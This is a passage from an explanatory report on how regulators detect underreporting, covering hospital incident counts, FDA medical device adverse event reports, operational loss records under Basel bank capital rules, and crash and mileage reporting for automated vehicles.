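Aviation also has an advantage over hospitals, because two organizations often have to report the same event. If an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude, both the crew and the controller should file a report. Suppose controllers reported 40 such events involving one airline, and the airline's crews reported 24 of them. By the same reasoning as matching compensation claims to mine operators' filings, the crews' reporting would be about 60 percent complete. That figure would give an authority much better grounds for questioning the airline than a low rate of reports per flight alone.

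### Padding the count

When filing few reports brings scrutiny, an organization can avoid it by filing trivial ones. Sherwood Forest would have reached its expected count with about 1,050 more reports in a year, or three a day. Staff could have filed that many about late meals or misprinted wristbands, without reporting any additional serious errors. The extra reports would also have lowered the share of the trust's reported incidents that involved harm, and CQC treated a lower share as a good sign.

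A report of no harm can still be important. A pharmacist who catches a tenfold overdose before a patient takes it has found something that other hospitals should know about, but a simple count gives this report the same weight as one about a late meal. Padding the count with trivial reports also makes the useful ones harder to find, although NHS England, which received about 250,000 reports a month in late 2024, reduces this problem by reviewing the most severe incidents first.

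Howell and colleagues suggest following Hong Kong in defining a few specific types of incident more tightly for national reporting, so that staff can concentrate on them. A rate based on such a list would be harder to inflate with trivial reports, such as late meals. CQC's second indicator had the same advantage because it counted only deaths and severe harm. But narrower counts are smaller, so they vary proportionally more by chance. For a trust of Sherwood Forest's size, chance alone would typically move the count of all incidents by about 1 percent from its expected value, and the count of deaths and severe harm by about 15 percent.

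## Medical devices: adverse event reports per unit sold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes millions of reports on medical devices, but usually only the manufacturer knows how many units of a device it has sold. Outsiders have to estimate sales, ask the company for the figure, or do without a rate. Incident rates are easier to calculate for English hospitals because they count their bed days.

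### What manufacturers must report

A manufacturer must report to FDA within 30 calendar days of learning, from any source, that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) gives a deadline of five working days for certain high-risk events. Manufacturers have considerable discretion in applying words such as "likely", much as railroads do in deciding whether an injury is work-related under FRA's rules.

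Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics have separate duties, which FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out. Doctors' offices have none. A hospital that suspects a device in a patient's death must tell both FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to FDA if it does not know who made the device, and it has 10 working days to do so, under the text in LegalFix's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*

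These reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), along with voluntary ones from patients and doctors. Schneider notes that more than 95 percent of the database's reports come from manufacturers. If a hospital tells a manufacturer about a serious injury and the manufacturer does not report it, FDA will often have no record of it.

Hospitals, however, report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer. FDA could therefore match the hospitals' death reports with the manufacturer's to judge how completely the manufacturer reports deaths, without knowing how many devices it had sold. An aviation authority could match crews' reports with controllers' in the same way. Matching death reports would miss deaths at home and deaths that hospitals failed to report.

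### Why FDA warns against calculating rates

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that these adverse event reports alone cannot show how often an event happens. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, a page for users of the raw data, explains that this is because companies and hospitals may underreport and the database lacks information on how much people use each device.

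The count of reports is also unreliable. A hospital, a manufacturer and a relative may all report the same death. News coverage or a lawsuit can prompt people to report events they otherwise would not have, which researchers call stimulated reporting. Because of these problems and the lack of a procedure count, *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a 2026 study of catheters that treat high blood pressure, did not compare one company's device with another's.

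The structure of the database also makes errors more likely. FDA supplies separate files for events, devices, patients and written narratives, which an analyst has to link by report number. One report may name two devices, so a careless join counts it twice. *A Primer to the Structure, Content and Linkage* (Ensign and Cohen, 2017) explains the files because naive use of them leads to mistakes.

Until 2019 the public database also left out many events that manufacturers had reported. FDA had exempted makers of certain devices from filing individual reports of well-understood problems and let them send periodic summaries instead, which did not appear in MAUDE. After press coverage, FDA ended these exemptions and published the old summaries. The exemptions could make an honest company look like an underreporter. If a company had 10,000 reportable events and sent 9,000 of them as summaries, MAUDE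 would show 1,000, a tenth of the count for an identical competitor without an exemption. FDA still lets manufacturers of many devices combine similar malfunctions in one summary report. Those summaries do appear in MAUDE, so analysts have to add up the events in each record instead of just counting records.

### Possible denominators and who has them

| Denominator | Where it fits best | Who has it |
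|---|---|---|
| Units sold | Products used once, such as test strips | The manufacturer, and some regulators in confidence |
| Units implanted | Hip joints, spinal rods | Hospitals and implant registries |
| Patient-years of use (one patient using the device for a year) | Insulin pumps, pacemakers | Registries and insurers, by estimate |
| Procedures | Catheters, surgical staplers | Hospitals and insurers |

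Sales are the easiest of these to collect, but they can mislead when one company is new to a market and another is well established. Take two invented manufacturers of insulin pumps that last several years:

| | Company A (established) | Company B (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps sold this year | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Average number of pumps in use this year | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports this year | 400 | 300 |
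| Reports per 1,000 pumps sold | 20 | 6 |
| Reports per 1,000 pumps in use | 4 | 6 |

Company B has less than a third of its competitor's rate of reports per pump sold, so it would be the one to inspect on that measure. But Company A has the lower rate per pump in use, which is the fairer comparison because a pump can fail in any year that someone wears it.

Even "unit" can mean different things for similar products. Some insulin pumps have a reservoir that the user refills for years, while others are disposable pods that the user replaces every three days. A patient on pods uses about 120 a year, so a rate per pod would be about 1/120 of the rate per patient.

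The reports and the sales also have to cover the same territory. MAUDE includes events from other countries, so dividing worldwide reports by American sales overstates the rate. If a company sells 500,000 units worldwide and 200,000 of them in the United States, the calculated rate will be 2.5 times too high.

Some studies get their denominators from the manufacturer. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of a device that fixes grafts inside the aorta, uses the manufacturer's figure of about 7,000 systems used by hospitals. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* uses yearly US sales of a gel used in radiation treatment, also supplied by its manufacturer. In both cases, the researchers had to trust the company's figures.

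*An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examined adverse events involving a spinal rod for children that surgeons can lengthen with a magnet. The study had no patient count from the manufacturer, so it took a published count of 3,000 patients up to May 2019 and assumed another 3,000 since. On that estimate, its 1,016 adverse events come to about one for every six children, or one for every 12 rods, since most children have two. If there were actually 6,000 later patients, the rate would be a third lower.

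Regulators can require manufacturers to provide sales data that researchers can only request. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to prepare periodic safety update reports. These must state sales volume, estimate how many people use the device and, where practicable, say how often they use it. Manufacturers give the reports to the private bodies that certify their devices. Regulators can obtain them, but the public generally cannot.

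Australia goes further for breast implants. Its device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), requires each supplier to report its supply figures, all adverse events and all complaints every six months, for Australia and the rest of the world. The TGA can therefore calculate the rate of reported adverse events per unit supplied for every company in the market.

### Insulin pumps: one comparison, two very different counts

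Ferguson and Lin (2024), in *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, compared the three companies that sold automated insulin pumps in the United States. Sales are confidential, so they used estimates, based for example on Medtronic's share of the diabetes market. They searched MAUDE for the pumps' names from 2016 to September 2023 and found 97 reports for Medtronic, 3 for Insulet and 1 for Tandem.

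Ferguson and Lin then multiplied every count by 100, assuming that only one event in 100 gets reported. This gave 2,771 events per 100,000 pumps for Medtronic, 300 for Insulet and 50 for Tandem. They argue that the multiplier is fair because it is the same for every company. But using one multiplier assumes that all three companies report the same share of events, and a regulator looking for underreporting would want to find out whether they do.

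The counts themselves are doubtful. Diabettech's *BetaBionics' iLet and the MAUDE Red Flag*, a blog post about a newer pump, searched the text of the reports up to January 2026 and found thousands more for the same three companies. The table divides both sets of injury counts by Ferguson and Lin's sales estimates:

| Company | Estimated US sales | Injury reports, Ferguson and Lin | Per 100,000 sold | Injury and death reports, Diabettech | Per 100,000 sold |
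|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic | 350,000 | 40 | 11.4 | 5,065 | 1,447 |
| Tandem | 200,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,508 | 754 |
| Insulet | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 589 | 589 |

The figures in the last column are too high, because the later search covers two more years of sales and another Medtronic model, and may include reports from abroad. Even so, sales growth can't explain a rise from 1 report to 1,508. The magazine Consumer Reports linked about 66,000 injuries between January 2019 and July 2020 to common diabetes devices, including pumps, glucose monitors and test strips. Ferguson and Lin's search probably missed most of the reports.

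Medtronic's injury rate was about 23 times Tandem's in the first search and about twice Tandem's in the second. A regulator using the first search would have had good reason to ask Tandem about missing reports, although Tandem had filed more than a thousand. Anyone who wants to use a low rate to justify an inspection should therefore first repeat the search in several ways.

Diabettech left malfunctions out of its comparison because companies differ so much in how readily they report them. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 study of a heart treatment, likewise cites variation in reporting practice and time on the market as reasons not to test for differences between systems.

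### Breast implants: rates from sales figures

Sales figures did settle one dispute about textured breast implants. Some women with these implants develop BIA-ALCL, a rare cancer of the immune system, next to the implant. Many of the cases involved implants made by Allergan. Swanson (2023), in *BIA-ALCL*, quotes defenders of textured implants who argued that this was to be expected because Allergan was the market leader. Dividing cases by sales tests that argument.

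In Australia and New Zealand, researchers looked for all cases of the implant-associated cancer and asked manufacturers for their sales. The Australasian Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgeons (2017) reported rates of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 7,000 for the more heavily textured implants from Allergan and Silimed, compared with 1 in 60,000 for a less textured one from Mentor. Market share cannot explain this roughly tenfold difference. Underreporting by Mentor is unlikely to explain it either, because doctors diagnose the cancer and the researchers did not rely on each company to count its own cases.

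The researchers could calculate a risk only for companies that agreed to supply sales data, although cases also occurred in women with other companies' implants. Withholding sales data thus protected a company from comparison, just as an employer that sends OSHA no form has no injury rate. Australia's six-monthly supply reports prevent companies from withholding this data from the regulator.

Rates based on sales can still be far too low. Swanson cites two studies that followed women with Allergan's textured implants and found risks of 1 in 2,207 and 1 in 355. Part of the gap exists because a woman with two implants counts twice in the sales figures but once in a study of patients. The cancer also usually appears years after the operation, so a company that has sold most of its implants recently will have few cases so far.

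An analysis commissioned by the TGA and marked "commercial in confidence" used sales from 1992 to 2018 to estimate the risk at each number of years after implantation. SCHEER (2021), the European Union's scientific committee on health and environmental risks, accepted a moderate weight of evidence that textured implants cause the cancer, but warned that estimates of its frequency rest on unsystematic case reports and the manufacturers' own sales data. British guidance, *Breast implant associated anaplastic large cell lymphoma (BIA-ALCL)* (2025), gives reported cases alongside sales figures, and at some point its publishers replaced the word "incidence" with "reporting rate".

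### Late reports

A company may also report an event long after the deadline. Alexander Everhart and colleagues measured this for a paper in *The BMJ* in 2025, comparing the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which FDA received the report. They covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

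| Time from learning of the event to reporting it | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports are known to have missed the deadline, or 16 percent of those with usable dates. They include 1,004 reports of deaths. BMJ Group opens by stating that over 1.2 million reports were late, but that total includes the reports with missing or invalid dates.

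Three of 3,028 companies filed 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to Schneider. Becton Dickinson filed 25.2 percent, Medtronic 19.5 percent and Dentsply 10.1 percent. This does not prove that they were slower than the rest, because a company that files a quarter of all reports will also file about a quarter of the late ones if it is only as slow as the average. To rank companies by punctuality, an analyst would divide each company's late reports by its total reports, which MAUDE does contain.

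Late reports often arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7 percent of the total. Its manufacturer sent other reports on time throughout the period, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Until then, FDA could not have detected the backlog from the flow of reports alone. If FDA had known how many people were using each monitor, comparing reports per user with competitors' might have revealed the backlog. This makes the monitor about the most favorable example in the device industry for targeting firms with low reporting rates.

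The study could not count reports that manufacturers never filed, and it relied on manufacturers' own dates for when they learned of events. Everhart and colleagues suggest that FDA or an outside group regularly publish a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. Such a list could backfire, because it would include companies that file a backlog of old reports but miss those that never file theirs.

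### How missing reports have been found

It is unclear whether any device regulator has ever inspected a company because its reporting rate was low compared with its competitors'. Regulators more often find underreporting through the company's own files. Manufacturers must keep records of the complaints they receive, and FDA inspectors can read them, pick out the events that met the reporting criteria and check whether the company reported each one. If it did not, FDA can send a warning letter, a formal notice that tells the company to correct its violations.

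Like OSHA's comparison of injury logs with medical files, this check needs no measure of exposure, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If an inspector identifies 20 complaints that the company should have reported and finds reports for 12 of them, the company could easily have reported anywhere from 40 to 80 percent of all its reportable complaints.

The best-known recent backlog was at Philips, which recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica then found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified FDA, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. A rate per unit might not have exposed the backlog. Even 5,000 withheld reports would lower the rate by only about 33 per 100,000 machines, which would be hard to tell from the effect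 of a difference in design or in how long people had owned the machines.

A federal court ordered Philips' sleep apnea business to improve safety, but neither the company nor its employees had faced a fine or prison when the think tank CEPR published the opinion piece *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*. The piece also cites a December 2025 GAO report, which found that FDA had ordered only four device recalls since 1990. Companies started nearly all the others themselves, so FDA relies on them to recall devices as well as to report problems.

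### The databases in 2026

In 2026, FDA began replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single system for all its products. AEMS launched on March 11, and FDA planned to add devices by the end of May, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Morgan Lewis. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a trade article from June, describes MAUDE as replaced. Manufacturers' reporting duties have not changed. Morgan Lewis expects the new search and charting tools to make it easier to compare products, but also expects more people to misread the comparisons. The tools do not include sales figures, so a chart of reports by company will still mostly show which companies are large.

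Everhart and colleagues want FDA to stop relying mainly on manufacturers' reports. If insurance claims and electronic health records included each device's identification code, researchers could count the patients who use a device and look for harm among them. FDA would then have a denominator for incident rates, and data on many of the incidents, from a source other than the manufacturer.

Since May 28, 2026, manufacturers in Europe have had to register new devices in a central database, EUDAMED, according to *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, a page by Ireland's regulator, HPRA. Registration lets a regulator list the competing products of a given type, the first step in forming a peer group. The module for incident reports and safety update reports was not among the four that became mandatory. DNV, a company that certifies devices, expected it in the third quarter of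 2026 in *EUDAMED mandatory use*, while Medical Device Network's *Medtech manufacturers urged not to delay addressing EUDAMED mandates* expected it to become mandatory by 2027. Until then, manufacturers report incidents through national systems. Once the module works, European regulators will be able to see a company's incident reports and sales volumes in the same place.

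## Banks: checking that operational loss records are complete

Bank supervisors are better placed than device regulators to check for underreporting, because a bank's income and most of its losses appear in the same audited accounts. Large banks also keep a separate database of their operational losses. *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standards, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. National authorities adapt these standards into their own rules. Operational losses include those from employee theft, computer failures, and settlements with customers who bought unsuitable products. A loan that a borrower cannot repay is normally a credit loss and stays out of the database.

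Supervisors want complete records because repeated losses can reveal weak controls. In some countries the records also affect how much capital a bank must have. Capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. A bank in one of these countries can lower its requirement by leaving losses out.

### How recorded losses change the capital requirement

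Under the Basel standardised approach, a bank calculates its operational risk capital in four steps:

1. It adds up its business indicator (BI), a measure of business volume that combines interest, fee and trading items, averaged over three years.
2. It multiplies the first €1 billion of the BI by 12 percent, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15 percent, and the rest by 18 percent. The total is the business indicator component (BIC).
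3. It calculates the loss component (LC), which is 15 times its average annual operational losses over the past ten years. An event counts if it cost at least €20,000 after recoveries, though national supervisors may raise this threshold to €100,000.
4. It multiplies the BIC by the internal loss multiplier:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is ln(e), or 1.

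In the Basel Committee's example, a bank with a business indicator of €35 billion has a business indicator component (BIC) of €5.37 billion. Its loss component would equal its BIC if its losses averaged €358 million a year. If it recorded only half of those losses, its internal loss multiplier would fall from 1 to 0.83 and its required capital would fall by 17 percent, or about €0.9 billion.

| Share of losses recorded, by value | Multiplier if true LC equals BIC | Multiplier if true LC is twice BIC |
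|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 0% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Each euro of recorded loss adds €1.50 to the LC, because the formula divides ten years of losses by 10 and multiplies by 15. For a bank whose LC equals its BIC, that raises required capital by about 44 cents for as long as the loss stays in the ten-year window. For a bank whose LC is only a tenth of its BIC, the increase is about €1. Banks with the smallest recorded losses relative to their BIC therefore gain the most per euro from omitting a loss.

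The yearly saving for the bank in the example is much smaller than the €0.9 billion reduction in its required capital, because capital is a form of funding and not an expense. If shareholders' money cost the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the reduction would save it about €73 million a year. To save that much, the bank would have to leave about €179 million of losses a year out of its database, and it would still have to pay for those losses.

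### Where the multiplier applies

Banks with a BI of €1 billion or less normally have a multiplier of 1 regardless of their losses. National supervisors may also fix it at 1 for every bank. Australia leaves loss history out of the calculation and Canada includes it, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* kept by ORX, an operational risk association. The European Union fixed the multiplier at 1 in the rules it has applied since January 2025, and Britain has done the same in rules due to take effect in January 2027.

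In March 2026, three US banking agencies proposed new capital rules for the largest banks (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). The proposed operational risk charge depends only on the business indicator component (BIC), with no loss multiplier, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize the package when EconoTimes published *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

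When the multiplier is fixed at 1, a bank no longer saves capital by hiding a loss or by preventing one, but it must still keep loss records. Under the Basel standard, banks with a BI above €1 billion must publish ten years of annual losses even where the multiplier is 1. The US proposal keeps the duty to collect and report loss data, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen in *Capital Recalibration*.

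Supervisors have a reason to want loss data even when it doesn't affect capital. Federal Reserve economists Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis found that a bank's past losses help predict its future losses, after controlling for many financial characteristics, and that the number of past losses is generally a better predictor than their size. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026), a submission on the US proposal, relies on this research. Curti and Migueis suggest that past losses reflect the quality of a bank's controls and its attitude to risk. Reporting habits could also explain part of the pattern, since a bank that leaves out many losses this year will probably do so next year too.

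### Matching the records with the accounts

The best check on completeness uses the general ledger, the bank's master record of its accounts. A bank must enter a loss in its database according to the date on which it appeared in the accounts, so a reviewer can match the two:

1. List the ledger entries likely to contain operational losses, such as fraud write-offs, fines, customer compensation and repairs. Include suspense accounts, where banks park items they have not yet classified.
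2. Look for each entry in the loss database, by date, amount and business unit.
3. Investigate the entries that have no match.
4. Compare the bank's legal provisions, the money it has set aside for expected settlements and penalties, with the legal losses in the database.

The last step is useful because a bank has to record a legal loss when it sets money aside for it, even if the case is still open. In the Committee's example, a bank makes a provision of €1 million in 2018 and settles for €1.2 million in 2019. It must record €1 million for 2018 and the remaining €0.2 million for 2019. If a bank's published accounts include a large provision and its loss data include nothing comparable, the bank needs to explain the difference.

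Ledger reconciliation is a form of record linkage, like matching miners' compensation claims with company filings. Here both sets of records come from the bank, but outside auditors examine the ledger. Omitting a loss from the ledger falsifies the accounts, which is much riskier for the people who do it than breaching data standards by omitting the loss from the database.

Some losses have no separate ledger entry. If a trader buys when she should have sold, the loss may disappear into the trading desk's overall result. Other losses overlap with credit risk. A borrower who forged his payslips and then defaulted has committed fraud, but if the bank already counts the loss in its credit risk calculation, the rules require it to leave the loss out of the operational data. A reviewer therefore has to check how a bank classifies losses as well as whether it records them.

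Recoveries also reduce recorded losses. Banks subtract insurance payments and money recovered from fraudsters, but only after receiving the money, and supervisors can ask for proof. A bank may also ask permission to exclude an old loss that no longer reflects its business, for example because it has sold the division responsible. Approvals should be rare, and the bank must publish the number and total value of its exclusions.

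### A shortage of losses just above the threshold

Small losses are more common than large ones, so a complete database should contain many losses just over €20,000. A shortage there suggests that staff are failing to report small losses or are valuing them slightly too low.

Suppose a bank has 200 losses of €40,000 or more, and that in its line of business the number of losses above a given size halves whenever the size doubles. It should then have 400 losses of €20,000 or more, spread as follows:

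| Size of loss | Expected number | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 to €25,000 | 80 | 35 |
| €25,000 to €30,000 | 53 | 50 |
| €30,000 to €40,000 | 67 | 66 |
| €40,000 or more | 200 | 200 |

Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in the first row. Many banks record losses well under €20,000 for their own purposes, so the supervisor could then check the losses just below that threshold. An unusual number at €19,000 would point to deliberate undervaluation.

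A bank can also get under the threshold by dividing one event into many. If hackers steal customer data and the bank pays 500 customers €2,000 each, it loses €1 million, but no single payment reaches €20,000. The Basel standard requires banks to group losses with a common cause into one event. Checking this means reading the descriptions of small losses, because a count of events above the threshold leaves them out.

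The test depends on knowing the normal pattern of loss sizes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), which covered 121 banks in 17 countries, found that this pattern was fairly consistent across regions but differed greatly between lines of business. At the median bank, 5 percent of corporate finance losses of €20,000 or more exceeded about €4.7 million, compared with about €0.7 million for trading and sales. A supervisor should therefore run the test separately for each line of business.

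The missing losses in the table total only about €1 million. They matter as a sign that branches are not reporting, much as a sprain missing from an injury log can lead an inspector to unrecorded fractures.

### Loss frequency compared with other banks

The 2008 exercise also gives the range of loss frequency among banks. Of the participants, 119 supplied internal loss data, and the Committee divided each bank's yearly number of losses of €20,000 or more by several measures of size:

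| Losses of €20,000 or more a year, per €1 billion of | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross income | 9.7 | 26.6 | 44.4 |
| Assets | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' money) | 6.3 | 18.9 | 32.5 |

At the median rate, a bank with €4 billion of gross income would average about 106 losses, and chance alone would usually keep its count between about 86 and 127. Yet a quarter of banks had rates that would give a bank of this size 39 losses or fewer, so the differences between banks must come mostly from how they work, what business they do and how fully they record losses. A supervisor who treated every count far outside the range expected from chance as suspicious would have to investigate a large part of the industry.

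The low loss rate of Japanese banks is hard to interpret. Their typical loss frequency was far below that of banks in other regions, whichever measure of size the Committee used. Poor collection of small losses is an unlikely cause, because all 18 Japanese banks had recording thresholds under €1,000 and together they submitted about 325,000 losses. Only 2,502 of those reached €20,000. Japanese banks earned more of their income from commercial banking than from retail banking, where losses are frequent. That cannot fully explain the low rate, because their losses were also low relative to income within retail banking. They may have had better controls or omitted larger losses, and the published figures are consistent with both explanations. A Japanese supervisor who compared each bank only with its domestic peers would not have noticed that the rate was low.

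The exercise also compared banks that were using or preparing to use their own models to set operational risk capital with the other banks. Most of the first group had passed a thorough supervisory review. Relative to size, the first group reported about as many losses of €20,000 or more as the other banks, but two to three times as many of €1 million or more. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision mentions both the first group's more mature data collection and its banks' size and complexity as possible reasons. Complexity seems the more likely reason, because immature collection would normally miss small losses more often than large ones.

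Even a good peer comparison would miss the omissions that save the most capital. Suppose the bank with €4 billion of gross income also has a BI of €4 billion and an LC equal to its BIC. Leaving out one €50 million settlement lowers its loss count by 1 and its required capital by about €23 million. Leaving out 40 losses of €25,000 lowers the count by 40 and the capital by less than €0.5 million. Comparing loss frequencies is therefore a way to check whether staff report routine events, and the ledger is a better place to look for a missing settlement. In the 2008 exercise, the 20 largest of 10.6 million losses made up 29.5 percent of the total amount, so tracing a few large items can account for much of the money.

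### Business volume as a measure of exposure

Income has one clear advantage as a denominator over the hours a mine reports, because a bank that overstated its income to lower its loss rate would be misstating its accounts and raising its BIC.

Income, though, is a crude measure of how often something could go wrong. A payment can fail whether the bank earns ten cents or ten euros from it, so a bank with high fees looks safer than one that processes the same payments for lower fees. The Risk Accounting Standards Board describes two payment platforms with similar income and activity, one running on old systems with unresolved audit findings and the other on well-tested systems. The BI could be about the same for both. Assets can be an even cruder measure, because payment and custody services handle large volumes of transactions with small balance sheets.

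A bank's loss rate also depends on its business mix. The median bank had 31.6 losses of €20,000 or more per €1 billion of retail banking income and 33.7 per €1 billion of retail brokerage income, the two highest rates of any business line. The number of transactions or accounts would be a better denominator than income for fraud and processing errors. No measure of current activity fits legal settlements well, because a bank may pay this year for products it sold ten years ago. The Committee's exercise had a milder form of this problem, since it compared several years of losses with income for 2007 alone.

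### When a bank's records look too clean

Under the Basel standard, banks must have their loss data independently reviewed, and national supervisors must periodically examine its quality. Banks must also record when each event happened, when staff discovered it and when it was entered in the accounts. Long gaps between the last two dates would show a supervisor that a bank is slow to recognize its losses, just as late reports show that a device maker is slow to report incidents.

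If the data fails the standard, the bank must hold at least 100 percent of its BIC. A bank with a multiplier of 0.83 therefore loses its discount. But the minimum doesn't raise the requirement for a bank that recorded only half its losses to bring its multiplier down from 1.24 to 1. To remove that bank's gain, the supervisor has to use a further power to impose a multiplier above 1. The minimum also has no effect where the multiplier is already fixed at 1, because every bank there already holds 100 percent of its BIC.

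The bank must publicly disclose that it has excluded its loss data for this reason, along with any resulting multiplier. Outsiders can therefore learn of a formal finding against a bank, but not of the private questions supervisors ask beforehand, so public disclosures are a poor guide to how often supervisors challenge a clean loss record.

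## Driverless cars: when the firm supplies its own mileage

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars but not the miles those cars drive. Anyone who wants a crash rate has to accept the company's mileage or estimate it. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can take a bank's income from its audited accounts.

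### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued its reporting order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and covers two kinds of technology. One is automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions and are used in robotaxis (taxis without a human driver). The other is Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed at the same time but require a human driver to keep watching the road.

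Companies that NHTSA names must report: makers of vehicles, makers of the equipment and software, and operators of automated vehicles. There were 106 of them in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Individual owners of cars with Level 2 assistance do not have to report.

A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Without this rule, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed control back to the driver a second earlier. The type of crash determines the deadline:

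| Type of crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Any vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other crashes with damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
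| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A company must report a crash once it has notice of it from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, even if it has not verified the facts. This makes Level 2 reports hard to compare across companies. A company whose cars transmit crash data will learn of most crashes, while a competitor without that data may learn of one only when a customer complains. The second company can obey the order fully and still file far fewer reports.

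The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day for each violation, close to the $30,011 that the largest railroads together paid for reporting failures in all of 2022.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the earlier rules in several ways:

- Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.
- They no longer report a Level 2 crash just because someone towed a vehicle away.
- They no longer report minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one.
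- If several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, only one has to report the crash, unless another has materially different information.
- A company with nothing to report in a given month no longer has to file a report confirming that.

NHTSA estimates that companies spend about 19,000 hours a year complying with the amended order, down from about 31,000. The agency found that duplicate reports had little value for investigations and sometimes caused confusion. But the last two changes also make underreporting harder to detect. When a software developer and a fleet operator both had to report the same crash, NHTSA could have compared their reports to measure how complete each company's were, much as an aviation authority could match pilots' reports with controllers'. A company that hid its crashes also used to have to make a false statement every month. Now it can file nothing,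 and NHTSA cannot distinguish that from a month without crashes.

The amendment also makes crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare directly. Some minor crashes no longer have to be reported, so a company's count will have fallen even if its cars and its honesty stayed the same.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order for three years. It received 14, most of them in favor, and kept the order unchanged. It expects about 5,400 new reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on Level 2 systems. None of the order's three requests covers a company's fleet mileage. NHTSA could ask for it, since the law lets it order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. But its purpose is to find defects in particular systems, and a single crash can justify opening an investigation whatever the company's mileage.

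### California's mileage reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles, collects mileage data. Vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the 12 months to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026). The figure comes from annual reports that also list disengagements, when the automated system stopped driving, often because a safety driver took over.

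Disengagements per mile were a poor measure of safety. The count included precautionary and routine takeovers, so a company with cautious test drivers looked worse than one whose drivers waited until the last moment to take over, just as a hospital that reported incidents openly could look dangerous.

California's DMV dropped disengagement reporting from the rules it adopted in April 2026 and is now phasing in. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers instead report takeovers prompted by a system failure, defined as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. Companies had asked for this change. The new count should be less noisy, but it leaves more to the manufacturer's judgment, because someone at the company has to decide whether the system failed or the driver was just being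 careful.

The rules also require data on miles traveled, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company applying to deploy its cars must submit its test miles and copies of the crash reports it sent to NHTSA, so the DMV will have both the crashes and the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

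California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* limits the crash reports to the year before the application but sets no such limit on the total test miles. Suppose a company drove 300,000 test miles over three years, including 100,000 in the last year, when it had two crashes. Dividing the crashes by the miles on its application gives 6.7 crashes per million miles, a third of the correct 20. The federal reports can also include crashes in other states, which would push the rate up.

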